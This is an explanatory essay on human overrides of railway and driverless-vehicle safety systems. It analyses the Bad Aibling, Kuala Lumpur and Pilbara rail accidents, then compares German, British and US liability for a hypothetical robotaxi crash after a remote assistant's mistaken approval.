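When the dispatcher set a route from Heufeld, the third station he controlled, to Bad Aibling, the line between them lit up yellow on the panel, but the line between Kolbermoor and Bad Aibling stayed dark. Near the controls he was using for the eastbound train, only a small square light showed that the line was reserved, and it did not show in which direction.

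An instruction from 1984 called for controls on lines of this kind that would require the dispatcher to press two buttons to change the permitted direction and would show that direction with arrows on the panel. But existing signal boxes had to be adapted only as far as the budget allowed, and Bad Aibling still lacked these controls 32 years later. The investigators believe the controls would have helped prevent the accident.

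The written rules were also poor. They were scattered across several manuals, and the local instructions contradicted themselves about which type of signalling the line had. They also left out the most important step, which was finding out why a signal would not clear before treating it as faulty.

The investigators question the substitute signal itself. Since 1943 German railways have normally let dispatchers switch it on regardless of the rest of the signalling. In Europe, only Germany and Austria allow this without extra restrictions such as proceeding on sight or a considerably lower speed. The investigators suggest adding such restrictions and disabling the substitute signal whenever the dispatcher has cleared a train in the opposite direction.

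One objection to disabling the substitute signal is that it exists for times when the equipment has failed, and a check that relied on the same equipment could block the signal just when staff needed it. But the relay that stored the direction of travel at Bad Aibling kept its setting even without power, so a check based on that relay would have worked during at least a power failure. For other failures, a procedure could require staff to call another person.

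#### The emergency call

The dispatcher recognised his mistake and made an emergency call, which the radio system registered at 6:46:20, 36 seconds before the collision. There were two types of emergency call, and he mistakenly chose the one that reaches maintenance workers and neighbouring dispatchers but not train drivers. He chose the wrong one again after the collision.

A train at 100 km/h covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, and these trains needed about 290 metres to stop from that speed, including the driver's reaction. The right call could therefore have prevented the collision or made it less severe, even allowing for the time the dispatcher needed to speak.

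He had never made a real emergency call and had practised the call to trains only in calm conditions. The investigators found no convincing safety benefit in offering two calls and recommended combining them under one button.

### Kuala Lumpur: a train that had lost its computers

The Kelana Jaya line in Kuala Lumpur normally runs without drivers. On 24 May 2021 the main on-board computer of train 40 failed at about 6:42 p.m. A standby computer took over, and the control centre emptied the train of passengers and started to return it to the depot. At 8:13 p.m. the standby computer failed too, according to WapCar. A driver then had to take the train through the tunnel under manual control.

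Malaysians Must Know the Truth (2021), a blog that reposted a news report on the official findings, describes two mistakes. The driver of train 40 was supposed to take it to a point near Dang Wangi station where it could return to automatic operation, but drove the wrong way, north towards KLCC station. Train 81 was waiting at KLCC with 213 passengers. The control centre had been holding it there with a manual route reservation, a block that staff place on a stretch of track, but lifted the block too early. Train 81 set off and hit train 40, injuring more than 200 people.

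The Malay Mail (2021) reported that a nine-member committee investigated the crash for the transport ministry and made 23 recommendations. In Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021), the transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, says the driver did not periodically report the number of the track section he was in, as he should have. The Weekend Leader's *KL metro collision due to non-compliance with operating procedures* (2021) reports that the driver and the controller both missed critical procedures, and that the committee also found weaknesses in the drivers' procedures.

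The section numbers mattered because they could have revealed that the train was going the wrong way. Suppose the numbers rise towards the north and the driver starts in section 20 with orders to go south. If he reports section 21 next, the controller knows that something is wrong. At 15 km/h, with sections 100 metres long, this report would come within 24 seconds. If the driver reports nothing, the controller can only assume that the train is moving as ordered.

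When both of train 40's on-board computers failed, the automatic system could no longer control it, and train 81's safety then depended on radio messages and a block that a person could lift. With equipment that detects trains independently of their computers, such as Copenhagen's track circuits, the system could have refused to release train 81 while anything still occupied the track ahead.

The chief executive of Prasarana, the operator, said in Free Malaysia Today's *Poor signal, delays pushed LRT driver to ignore SOPs* (2021) that the driver and the control centre followed the procedures at first, then ignored them under pressure because the radio signal was poor and the service was running late. This account is plausible, though an operator has an interest in blaming circumstances. Staff usually face these conditions when they have to move a train by hand, since a train that has broken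 down in a tunnel delays the whole line.

The official explanation changed within weeks. The day after the collision, The Star's *LRT train mishap* (2021) quoted the minister as blaming the negligence of train 40's driver. The committee later faulted the control centre as well. Chung Yi Fan, a former ministry official, had criticised the ministry for blaming the driver. In Malaysians Must Know the Truth's *Make full LRT accident report public, urges ex-MOT officer* (2021), he called for the full report to be published so that outsiders could judge how thorough the investigation had been. This was a fair request, particularly because the ministry's own secretary-general had led the committee.

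The minister told MalaysiaNow (2021) that the inquiry was meant to find the cause of the collision and improve public transport, not to prove anyone guilty. The inquiry's findings therefore imposed no penalty, and they do not settle what Prasarana owed the injured passengers. In the Bad Aibling case, by contrast, a criminal court convicted the dispatcher within ten months.

### Western Australia: a deliberate derailment

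The mining company BHP runs iron ore trains from its mines around Newman to the coast at Port Hedland. On 5 November 2018 one of them rolled away with nobody on board. It was 2.86 kilometres long and weighed 42,500 tonnes, according to Mining Monthly's *What led to a runaway train*.

The sequence began when a safety system stopped the train about 211 kilometres south of Port Hedland. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that the front locomotive had lost contact with a monitor at the rear of the train, which triggered an automatic brake application. The driver alerted train control, applied the independent brake in the locomotive and got out to set the handbrakes on the 268 ore cars. The protection also stopped an empty ore train on the adjacent track.

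Train control sent a maintenance crew to help, but the crew began applying handbrakes to the wrong train, according to The New Daily's *Handbrakes applied to wrong BHP iron ore train before Pilbara runaway derailment* (2019). The brakes that had stopped the loaded train did not hold it, and at about 4:40 a.m. it started to roll.

The train ran uncontrolled for about 91 kilometres. Controllers in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, then decided to derail it at Turner South by sending it through a crossover, a pair of points that leads from one track to the other. The ATSB puts the end of the run at about 5:26 a.m., so the train had averaged almost 120 km/h.

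*Runaway train travelled at high speed for 56 miles without driver* (Baynes, 2019) gives the train's top speed as 101 mph, or about 162 km/h. The derailment destroyed two locomotives, 245 ore cars and about two kilometres of track, but nobody was hurt.

#### What the derailment prevented

The train still had about 120 kilometres to go to Port Hedland, roughly an hour at its average speed. At its top speed of 45 m/s it had a kinetic energy of

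½ × 42,500,000 kg × (45 m/s)² ≈ 43 billion joules,

about as much as ten tonnes of TNT release. Buffers at the end of the line could not have absorbed that.

Nobody can know whether the train would have got that far. It might have left the rails on a bend or slowed on a level stretch. But the controllers did not need to be certain it would kill someone. Derailing it in a remote place with nobody on board would cause a loss of equipment, while letting it run risked the lives of anyone on or near the track ahead. Waiting would also have left them fewer places to derail it, because the train covered about two kilometres every minute.

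#### Causes and legal consequences

The ATSB published its final report, *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022), more than three years later. The bureau's lesson in *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* goes beyond the crew's mistake. An operator that changes several complex systems that must work together should look for hazards in the whole arrangement, not only in each part. A similar lesson applies to the Yokohama accident.

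The bureau also examined the drivers' rosters and how much sleep they allowed, but did not conclude that fatigue had contributed. BHP nevertheless brought in outside fatigue experts and formed a group to improve the rosters.

The ATSB investigates accidents to improve safety and does not apportion blame, so its findings do not settle the legal questions. The controllers were in a stronger position because they sacrificed their own company's train and track to protect other people. If they had steered the train into somebody else's property, a court might have had to decide whether the danger justified the damage and who should pay for it.

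Rio Tinto, another mining company in the region, runs ore trains with no driver on board for most of the journey. Controllers at its operations centre in Perth supervise them. If one stops far from a depot and needs its handbrakes applied, somebody has to travel to it first, so its other brakes must hold it for longer.

### Who could have corrected the mistake

In each of the three accidents, someone acted on a false belief while another person had, or could easily have obtained, the information to correct it.

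| Place | Mistaken belief | Person who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad Aibling | The eastbound signal was red because of a fault | The westbound driver, who had a clear signal |
| Kuala Lumpur | Train 81 could safely leave KLCC | Train 40's driver, by reporting his track sections |
| Western Australia | The crew was securing the loaded train | The train's driver or train control, by checking the train's number with the crew |

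At Bad Aibling, the dispatcher could have corrected his belief that the line was free by asking the driver of the westbound train about his signal. The train stood at Kolbermoor for more than four minutes, and the dispatcher had reached the driver by radio earlier that morning. He was expecting the driver to call, because drivers who waited there for an oncoming train usually reported that they had stopped. But this driver had a clear signal and no reason to think he was waiting for another train.

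A second dispatcher beside him would have been less useful, because both would have seen the same dark line on the same panel. Two remote assistants who share one camera view have a similar limitation.

### Conditions for a justified override

An override needs one named person who decides on it and can explain why the equipment refused. If that person can't find the reason, they should treat the refusal as justified until someone has checked the track. In Kuala Lumpur, the driver and the control centre were each responsible for part of the task, and neither kept track of all of it. At Bad Aibling, one man had full authority, but nothing required him to find out why the signal was red.

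The named person should then get confirmation from somebody with a separate view of the situation. This takes little time if overrides are rare. Dispatchers at Bad Aibling used the substitute signal 12 times in the three months up to the accident, including twice that morning. A two-minute call for each use would have taken 24 minutes in total.

Low speed limits the damage if the confirmation is wrong. With the braking values from the Copenhagen example, a train can stop within 100 metres from 44 km/h. If another train is approaching at the same speed, each has only 50 metres, and the limit falls to 30 km/h. The restriction must therefore apply to every train that could be on the line. At Bad Aibling, an order to proceed on sight would have slowed only the eastbound train, because the westbound driver had a clear signal. If the eastbound train had continued from its last stop at 20 km/h and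 the other had approached at 100 km/h, they would have met about half a minute later than they did. The dispatcher would have had more time for his emergency call and the impact would have been less violent, but the trains might still have collided.

A permission to move should expire after a few minutes, as a delayed order to a car should, but a block that holds a train in place should never expire by itself. In Kuala Lumpur, the safe rule would have been to hold train 81 until train 40 had reached the agreed point and both train 40's driver and the controller had confirmed its position.

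The equipment should also record each override when it happens, together with the person's stated reason. At Bad Aibling, counters registered how often staff used the special keys, and staff had to log each use. The dispatcher made his entries for that morning only after the accident, from memory, when his supervisor told him to. If the equipment had required a reason before he could use the substitute signal, he might have looked at the panel again. Over time, such records also show whether staff override a system so often that it needs repair.

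#### Commands that cause damage on purpose

These conditions suit moving a train safely, but the command at Turner South was meant to destroy one, and a low speed was impossible. If the protection had blocked every command that causes damage, the train would have continued towards Port Hedland.

But a control room that can derail an empty ore train can also derail a full passenger train, by mistake or because an intruder has gained access. The system should therefore require stronger evidence for this command than for an ordinary override. Two controllers should have to confirm separately that nobody is on board or near the chosen derailment site, and that every gentler way of stopping the train has failed. The runaway lasted 46 minutes, which left time for such checks. If the controllers cannot establish whether the train is empty, the system should refuse to derail it but still let them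 slow it down or clear the track ahead.

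## One accident under German, British and American law

A court sent the Bad Aibling dispatcher to prison, but separate rules govern compensation for injured people. In Germany, the company that runs a driverless vehicle owes compensation without proof of fault. Britain is moving towards a system in which the vehicle's insurer pays first. In the United States, an injured person usually has to prove that somebody was negligent or that the vehicle was defective.

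### The accident

An empty robotaxi comes up behind a delivery van in a narrow one-way street. The only way past is a cycle lane that cars may not normally enter. The car turns towards the gap, stops, and sends a remote assistant a request for approval to pass at 15 km/h.

The live video briefly shows an eight-year-old girl stepping into the road in front of the van, which then hides her. The assistant overlooks her and approves the manoeuvre four seconds later. The car's sensors also detected her, but its software stops tracking a hidden pedestrian after two seconds, so its last check finds a clear path. The girl runs out two metres ahead of the moving car. With a half-second response and hard braking, the car needs about 3.3 metres to stop, so it hits her.

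She survives with a severe brain injury. For simplicity, her care, lost earnings and pain come to 12 million in each country's currency, although real awards would differ. The assistant works for the company that owns and runs the car. A separate manufacturer built the car and its software. Waymo develops its own driving software and also runs its cars, so it could face claims both as developer and as operator.

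### Germany: the keeper pays without fault

Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper owes compensation for any injury or damage the vehicle causes in operation. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the Bundestag's research service, explains that only force majeure excuses the keeper. A software error does not normally count as force majeure, because it is one of the vehicle's own risks. The girl's parents therefore don't have to prove that the assistant was careless or the software defective, and they can claim directly from the keeper's insurer.

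The girl's own behaviour doesn't reduce the claim. Under the German Civil Code, children under ten are not responsible for their part in an accident with a motor vehicle unless they acted intentionally.

The 2021 reform also closed a gap for slow vehicles. Section 8 of the Act exempts vehicles that cannot exceed 20 km/h from strict liability, which could have left people harmed by slow driverless shuttles without this protection. The German government's bill removed the exemption for vehicles driving autonomously.

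CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* puts the limit on strict liability at €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property damage, twice the ordinary amounts. Few claims come near this, but care costing €150,000 a year adds up to €10.5 million over 70 years, before any discount for early payment. The girl's claim exceeds the limit by €2 million, and her parents need to prove fault or a defective product to recover the excess.

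#### The assistant's fault

Under German law the assistant acts as the technical supervisor or one of the supervisor's helpers, and should not have released a manoeuvre that endangered road safety. The girl was visible on the screen, so a court could well find the assistant negligent.

Her parents would have to prove that the supervisor was at fault, however. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the supervisor is liable under general tort law, not under the rule for drivers, which presumes fault until the driver disproves it. If the same employee had steered the car past the van from a control station instead of assisting it, the employee would probably have had to disprove fault, because the remote driving ordinance treats a remote operator as the driver.

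The assistant is unlikely to pay much personally, because the keeper must also insure the supervisor. CMS overlooks this duty when it writes that Germany has no compulsory insurance specific to autonomous vehicles. German employment law also protects employees who cause damage at work through slight negligence, and usually splits the loss between employee and employer if the negligence is more serious.

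The company is also liable for its own negligence, without the €10 million limit, if it gave assistants too many requests or too little training. The same applies if it neglected the maintenance or daily checks that the Act requires and this contributed to the accident. If a dirty camera had hidden the girl from the assistant, her parents could point to the missing check instead of arguing about how quickly a person should spot a child on a screen.

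The position changes if an intruder sent the approval because, according to CMS, the keeper is generally not responsible for unauthorised use unless its negligence made that use possible. The manufacturer can then be liable if it neglected its cybersecurity duties. The girl could therefore be worse off after a hacked approval than after a careless one, because she might lose her easiest claim, the one against the keeper.

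#### The check that failed

The manufacturer could argue that the vehicle's duty to refuse covers only manoeuvres that the supervisor sets, whereas the car proposed this one and the assistant only released it. The rule's wording partly supports this argument. But the Act also requires every driverless vehicle to have a system for avoiding accidents, whoever suggested the manoeuvre. A system that discards its record of a child after two seconds is hard to defend under either rule.

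Even so, a breach of the Act does not automatically give the girl a claim against the manufacturer. She can sue for negligent design or under product liability law, which requires a defect but no fault. Germany's Product Liability Act of 1989 covers the car and its built-in software. It caps total compensation for injuries caused by one product, or by identical products with the same defect, at €85 million, well above her claim.

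German courts have had little chance to test any of this. On 27 April 2026, the Federal Motor Transport Authority told the parliament's research service that no Level 4 vehicle then had an operating permit.

### The new European product liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, makes the manufacturer's position harder. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its new Product Liability Act on 27 October 2026, in time for the deadline. Cars placed on the market by 8 December 2026 remain under the 1989 Act, even if they hit somebody years later.

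Under the new rules, software is a product in its own right, so the girl could sue a separate software company as well as the carmaker. Mondaq's *Neues Produkthaftungssystem*, which discusses the government's draft, explains that the maker of a component is liable if it agreed to the component's integration and the component caused the damage.

An update could also change which law applies. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) summarises a rule that treats substantially modified products as new ones. Suppose the operating company bought the robotaxi in 2025, and a 2027 update enabled it to pass vans by driving in cycle lanes. The girl's lawyers could argue that the update made it a new product. The courts have not yet decided how large a software change must be to count as substantial.

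According to the same summary, a manufacturer often keeps control of a product after selling it, for example through updates, and courts will consider this when deciding whether the product was defective. If a manufacturer knew from other incidents that its cars stopped tracking pedestrians who were hidden from view, it could not rely in its defence on what it knew when it sold them.

#### How the girl would prove a defect

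She must still prove her injury, the defect and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes one if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
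- If proof remains excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the court can presume a defect or its causal role once she shows that it is likely.

The presumption about safety requirements suits her case best. The robotaxi's software deleted her from memory as its designers intended, so the car did not obviously malfunction. But if the car breached the German duty to refuse or the duty to have an accident-avoidance system, that breach would support the presumption, and the manufacturer would then have to show that the car was safe enough.

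Disclosure matters because the company holds most of the evidence. The girl's parents know that the car hit her, but not that its sensors had detected her earlier. If they sue and show that their claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant material. Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act* lists design records, test documents and product monitoring data as examples in the draft. The manufacturer may even have to compile a new document from its data. The parents cannot demand this before suing, so they need some initial evidence of their own, which could come from the data that the keeper has to store about each intervention.

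According to A&O Shearman, the Bundestag extended disclosure to third parties, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities. A company that supplied only the control room's screen software might have to disclose what the assistant saw. Third parties may withhold trade secrets, and their failure to disclose evidence does not create a presumption that the product was defective. For sensitive material such as source code or training data, the court can appoint an expert, and at first only the parties' lawyers may see the evidence.

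If the manufacturer is abroad, the new law lets victims sue others, such as the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. A small representative office could hardly pay €2 million, let alone €12 million. The Bundestag has asked the government to examine whether these representatives should carry insurance, but its resolution is not binding.

#### Does the assistant's approval excuse the manufacturer?

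Much of the answer is in Article 13 of the Directive, under which a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when somebody else's act also contributed to the damage. If the software was defective, the girl can claim her full loss from the manufacturer even though the assistant approved the manoeuvre. The manufacturer can then seek a contribution from the operating company.

The manufacturer can still argue that the car was not defective, because it was designed to work with trained staff and because a car that remembered every hidden pedestrian would constantly stop for people who had gone indoors. Constant stopping is a real design problem, but waiting another five seconds behind a van is only a short delay. A manufacturer that designs a car to ask people for help can also foresee that they will make mistakes.

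If the manufacturer ran the remote assistance, the girl's lawyers could also argue that an unsafe approval made the whole product defective. The new law treats a digital service as a component if the product needs it to work. The Directive's examples are automatic services such as traffic data for navigation, so it is unclear whether a human answer sent over a data link qualifies. If it did, the girl's lawyers would no longer have to prove that the assistant was negligent.

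#### Who bears the loss in the end

In Germany, the keeper's insurer would normally pay first and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such claims often fail because insurers cannot prove a specific breach of duty and have limited access to the vehicle's data. The Directive lets an insurer that has taken over the victim's claim use the same rules on evidence as the victim. Insurers may therefore benefit from disclosure more often than victims, who have usually been paid by then.

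If the case reached court, the judges would divide the loss according to how much each side contributed. Nobody knows how a German court would weigh a two-second memory against a four-second oversight, but if it attributed 60 per cent to the software and 40 per cent to the operating company, the manufacturer would bear €7.2 million and the keeper's side €4.8 million.

In Germany, anyone who negligently injures somebody can face criminal charges, so prosecutors could charge the assistant, a manager or an engineer. They could not charge the companies, because German criminal law applies only to people, but the authorities can fine a company for offences by its managers. CMS notes that criminal liability for defective products is well established in Germany, but that how it applies to autonomous driving remains unclear. An engineer who set the memory to two seconds after careful tests would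 be in a much better position than one who ignored reports of near misses.

### Britain: the insurer pays first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. As in Germany, the victim doesn't have to prove fault. Compensation for injuries has no upper limit, so the girl could claim the whole £12 million from the insurer. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to her, such as the manufacturer.

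Unlike German law, the 2018 Act has no fixed age below which a child's own carelessness is irrelevant. In *Jackson v Murray* (2015), a 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school minibus in Scotland into the path of a car. The Supreme Court reduced her damages by half. A court would expect much less of an eight-year-old, and might make no reduction. But if the girl in the invented accident were 13, a similar reduction would cost her £6 million.

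#### Was the car driving itself?

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 refines the definition on which the claim depends. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. An assistant who approves one manoeuvre and turns to the next request is not monitoring the car or its surroundings in this way, so the car was probably driving itself and its insurer would have to pay.

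The answer is less certain if the assistant watches with a finger on the stop button as the car passes the van. The insurer could argue that the special rule no longer applied because somebody was monitoring the car. The girl would then have to prove negligence, although ordinary compulsory insurance would still cover the claim. It would be odd for a victim to lose her simplest claim because the company had supervised the car more carefully. A court could avoid this result by treating the stop button as a backup to the car's own driving, but no court has had to decide this.

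#### The authorised entity and the licensed operator

Under the 2024 Act, every authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A robotaxi has nobody on board ready to take over, so its journeys also need a licensed operator to oversee them and deal with problems such as breakdowns. In the invented accident, the manufacturer would probably be the authorised entity and the assistant's employer the operator.

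These responsibilities are mainly towards the regulator. It can order a company to correct a problem or compensate people affected by it, impose fines, and suspend an authorisation or licence. It doesn't have to wait for the girl's claim to finish.

The Act also requires the government's safety principles to achieve at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. A careful driver who saw a child disappear in front of a van would wait for her to reappear. The authorised entity would struggle to argue that its car met this standard just because somebody in an office had told it to go.

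The manufacturer's liability for compensation still depends on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the EU's old product liability rules. The new Directive does not bind Britain, so the girl or her insurer could not rely on its presumptions and would have to prove that the car was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The car is clearly a product, but it remains uncertain whether software supplied separately is one. If the car was defective, the assistant's mistake would not defeat the claim, although a court could divide the final loss between the companies.

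#### Whom prosecutors could charge

British driving offences apply to drivers. In *R v MacDonagh* (1974), the Court of Appeal held that a driver must, in a substantial sense, control the movement and direction of the car. It decided that a man who had pushed a car with his shoulder against the door pillar and a hand on the steering wheel was not its driver. An assistant who approves a path controls even less of the steering, so a conviction for careless driving seems unlikely.

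The companies face a greater risk. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an employer must protect people outside its workforce as far as is reasonably practicable. Prosecutors could argue that the operator gave assistants too little time to look for pedestrians. The 2024 Act also creates offences for companies that withhold safety information or give false information about safety, with a more serious version if somebody dies or is seriously injured. If the manufacturer had known about the two-second memory and left it out of its application, its managers could face prosecution even though the assistant did not.

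#### If the assistant had steered

The Law Commission of England and Wales dealt with remote driving separately in *Remote Driving: Advice to Government* (2023). It wanted to prohibit driving from beyond the line of sight without a safety driver on board, unless the company had special permission. In the longer term, it proposed licensing companies and banning people overseas from driving cars in Britain.

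The Commission would treat the person at the controls as the driver. They could be prosecuted for careless driving, but not for something beyond their control, such as a failed connection. Victims would receive compensation whether or not the remote driver was at fault.

Under this advice, the girl would have much the same protection whether the employee had approved the car's path or steered the car along it. Only the employee's criminal risk would change. This division is sensible, because a child behind a van cannot know whether an employee in a control room is steering the car or only approving its path. The 2024 Act did not set up the proposed licensing system for remote driving.

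#### What applies in late 2026

Much of this regime still depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the Department for Transport announced that it would bring forward pilots of self-driving passenger services to spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. The insurer's duty under the 2018 Act already exists, but it applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as automated or, under the later Act, authorised.

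A car in an early pilot might therefore fall outside it. The girl would have to prove that the assistant, the company or the manufacturer was at fault, or that the car was defective. If she succeeded against the company, its compulsory insurance would pay. Until the new system is complete, a British victim's legal position could be closer to an American victim's than it appears from the two Acts.

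### The United States: the victim has to prove a claim

American law has no general equivalent of the German keeper's strict liability. The girl's health insurance or a public programme would normally pay for her treatment first, and could later reclaim money from a settlement. Her parents would sue the operating company for negligence and the manufacturer for a defective design. They generally cannot sue the liability insurer directly until they win a judgment.

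The amount available depends on the state. California requires manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance or other means. Texas requires the ordinary minimum cover of $30,000 for one injured person. Large robotaxi companies can pay more from their own funds, but a small operator in Texas might be unable to pay for even one year of the girl's care.

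#### The assistant and the employer

To win a negligence claim, the parents have to show that the assistant acted less carefully than a reasonable person in the same position and that this caused the injury. An employer is liable for its staff's negligence in the course of their work, so the parents would normally claim against the company. They could also argue that the company itself was negligent because it trained its staff poorly, employed too few of them or gave them a confusing screen.

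A company that hired its assistants through a contractor, as Cruise did, could argue that they were not its employees. Courts look mainly at who had the right to control the work, so this argument would be weak if the company wrote the instructions, designed the screens and decided how quickly assistants should answer.

It is less clear whether the car itself can be "negligent". In *Nilsson v. General Motors*, a motorcyclist who had collided with a Cruise test car in San Francisco in 2017 claimed that the car had driven negligently. The parties settled in 2018, so the court never decided whether to hold driving software to the standard of a careful driver. That standard would help the girl, because her lawyers could compare the car's driving with a careful driver's without first identifying the faulty line of code.

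#### Two tests for a defective design

California courts use two tests for defective design, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It is also defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and under this test the manufacturer has to justify the design once the victim shows that it caused the injury. A court would probably decide the girl's case on the second test, since ordinary consumers know little about how long a car should keep a hidden pedestrian in its memory.

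In Texas, the victim has to prove that there was a safer alternative design that was technically and economically feasible and would have significantly reduced the risk without making the product much less useful. Her lawyers could propose a ten-second memory. An expert's replay of 1,000 recorded stops would be strong evidence if it showed that the longer memory would have prevented this collision and added an average wait of one second. If the average wait were a minute, the manufacturer could argue that the longer memory would make the car impractical.

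American lawyers can usually demand internal documents and question employees under oath before trial. This gives the girl wider access to evidence than German disclosure does, but the process is slow and expensive. Many cases settle before a court decides them.

#### How a jury could divide the damages

Suppose a jury finds the operating company 60 per cent responsible and the manufacturer 40 per cent. Of the $12 million, $8 million is for care and lost earnings and $4 million for pain and other losses without a market price.

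In California, each of them is liable for the full $8 million but only for its own share of the other $4 million. In Texas, a defendant is normally liable for the whole amount only if its share exceeds 50 per cent. The difference becomes important if the operating company goes bankrupt and has no insurance:

| State | What the girl can still claim from the manufacturer |
|---|---|
| California | $8 million + 40% of $4 million = $9.6 million |
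| Texas | 40% of $12 million = $4.8 million |

If the manufacturer went bankrupt instead, the operating company would owe $10.4 million in California and the full $12 million in Texas, so neither state is always better for the victim. In Texas, a manufacturer has a strong reason to persuade the jury that the assistant was mostly to blame, because this can cut what it owes by half or more if the operating company cannot pay.

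The approval would excuse the manufacturer completely only if the court treated the assistant's mistake as a new and unforeseeable cause of the accident. That would be hard to argue, because the manufacturer had designed the car to ask people for approval.

The closest verdict, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, involved a car with a driver. He was using Tesla's Autopilot before a fatal crash in 2019, but was looking for his dropped phone and had pressed the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. The verdict shows that a human command does not necessarily excuse a manufacturer. But a jury's verdict under Florida law does not bind courts in California or Texas, and Autopilot, unlike a driverless system, requires the driver's constant attention.

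#### Statutes that name an operator

California and Texas both define the operator of a driverless vehicle, but those definitions do not determine who pays for an injury. In California, if nobody sits in the driver's seat, the operator is the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage. For a robotaxi, that would normally be the company that sends it out. An assistant who joins halfway through the trip would not be the operator under this definition, because the technology was already engaged.

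A Texas law from 2017 treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, but only for assessing compliance with traffic law. If driving through the cycle lane was illegal, the police could charge the owner with the violation. The girl would still have to prove her claim for damages under the ordinary rules.

Congress had not settled these questions either. In early 2026, a House subcommittee considered a new version of the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require manufacturers to keep a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. Markey's Stay in Your Lane Act would confine driverless vehicles to the conditions for which their manufacturers designed them. Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapses and has to be reintroduced. Under existing federal law, meeting a federal vehicle standard does not by itself protect a manufacturer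 from a claim for damages.

#### Settlements and prosecutions

The woman the Cruise car dragged in San Francisco settled with the company. Fortune reported in 2024 that she received between $8 million and $12 million. The settlement gives an idea of what such a claim can be worth, but no court ruled on whether the software was defective or the remote staff had been careless.

Prosecutors have so far found it easier to act against a person in the car than against its manufacturer. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Herzberg's family had settled with Uber within weeks of the crash.

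A remote assistant is harder to charge as a driver. But anyone can commit the Texas offence of injuring a child, and criminal negligence, a gross departure from ordinary care, is enough. Overlooking the girl once would hardly qualify, but approving requests without looking at the screen might. A company can also commit crimes. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

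### The answers side by side

In the table, "untested" means that no published judgment appears to have decided the point for a driverless vehicle.

| Question | Germany | Britain | California and Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the victim first? | The keeper's insurer, up to €10 million, without proof of fault | The vehicle's insurer, without proof of fault, if the 2018 Act covers the vehicle (untested) | Usually her health insurer, for treatment; the companies after a settlement or judgment |
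| Who bears the loss finally? | The keeper's insurer, unless it can recover from the manufacturer (untested) | The vehicle's insurer, unless it can recover from the manufacturer or another party at fault (untested) | The operating company and the manufacturer, in shares that a jury sets or a settlement leaves open |
| Whom can the state prosecute? | The assistant, managers or engineers for negligent injury; it can only fine companies (untested for software design) | The companies for unsafe work or false safety information; the assistant probably only if they drove (untested) | Companies for false reports; in Texas, anyone who injures a child through criminal negligence (untested for assistants) |
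| Does a human command excuse the manufacturer? | No, if a defect contributed (untested) | No, if a defect contributed (untested) | Probably not, if the mistake was foreseeable, but it can reduce the manufacturer's share (untested) |

### If the vehicle refuses and delays an ambulance

Now suppose that the car's software keeps a record of the girl. The car rejects the assistant's approval and stays at an angle behind the van, blocking both the lane and the cycle lane. The girl goes home unhurt. An ambulance on its way to a man in cardiac arrest gets stuck behind the car for six minutes, and he survives with brain damage.

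He must first prove that the delay caused the damage, which would be difficult. Suppose that, of 100 similar patients, 60 would suffer brain damage even if the ambulance came on time, and 85 would after a six-minute delay. The delay then accounts for only 25 of the 85 cases, or about 29 per cent. In England and the two American states he would normally have to show a probability of more than 50 per cent that the delay caused his damage, so his claim would fail. In Germany the judge must be convinced, which is usually a harder standard to meet.

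Courts have generally refused to compensate patients for the lost chance alone. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a boy lost a 25 per cent chance of avoiding permanent damage because of a late diagnosis, and the House of Lords awarded him nothing for it. A Californian appeal court and the Texas Supreme Court rejected similar medical claims in the early 1990s. If only 20 of the 100 patients would have suffered damage without the delay and 50 with it, the delay would explain 60 per cent of the cases. The man could then win on this point in Britain or the United States, but he would still have to show that somebody was liable.

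#### Liability for standing still

In Germany, a car that has stopped in traffic can still be in operation, so the keeper's strict liability might apply even though the law had required the car to refuse. But a court would also ask whether the rule is meant to protect a patient several streets away against the effects of a traffic jam. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a motorway service area's claim for income it lost when the road closed after a vehicle damaged a bridge. The patient's case is stronger because he suffered physical harm, but no court has decided one like it.

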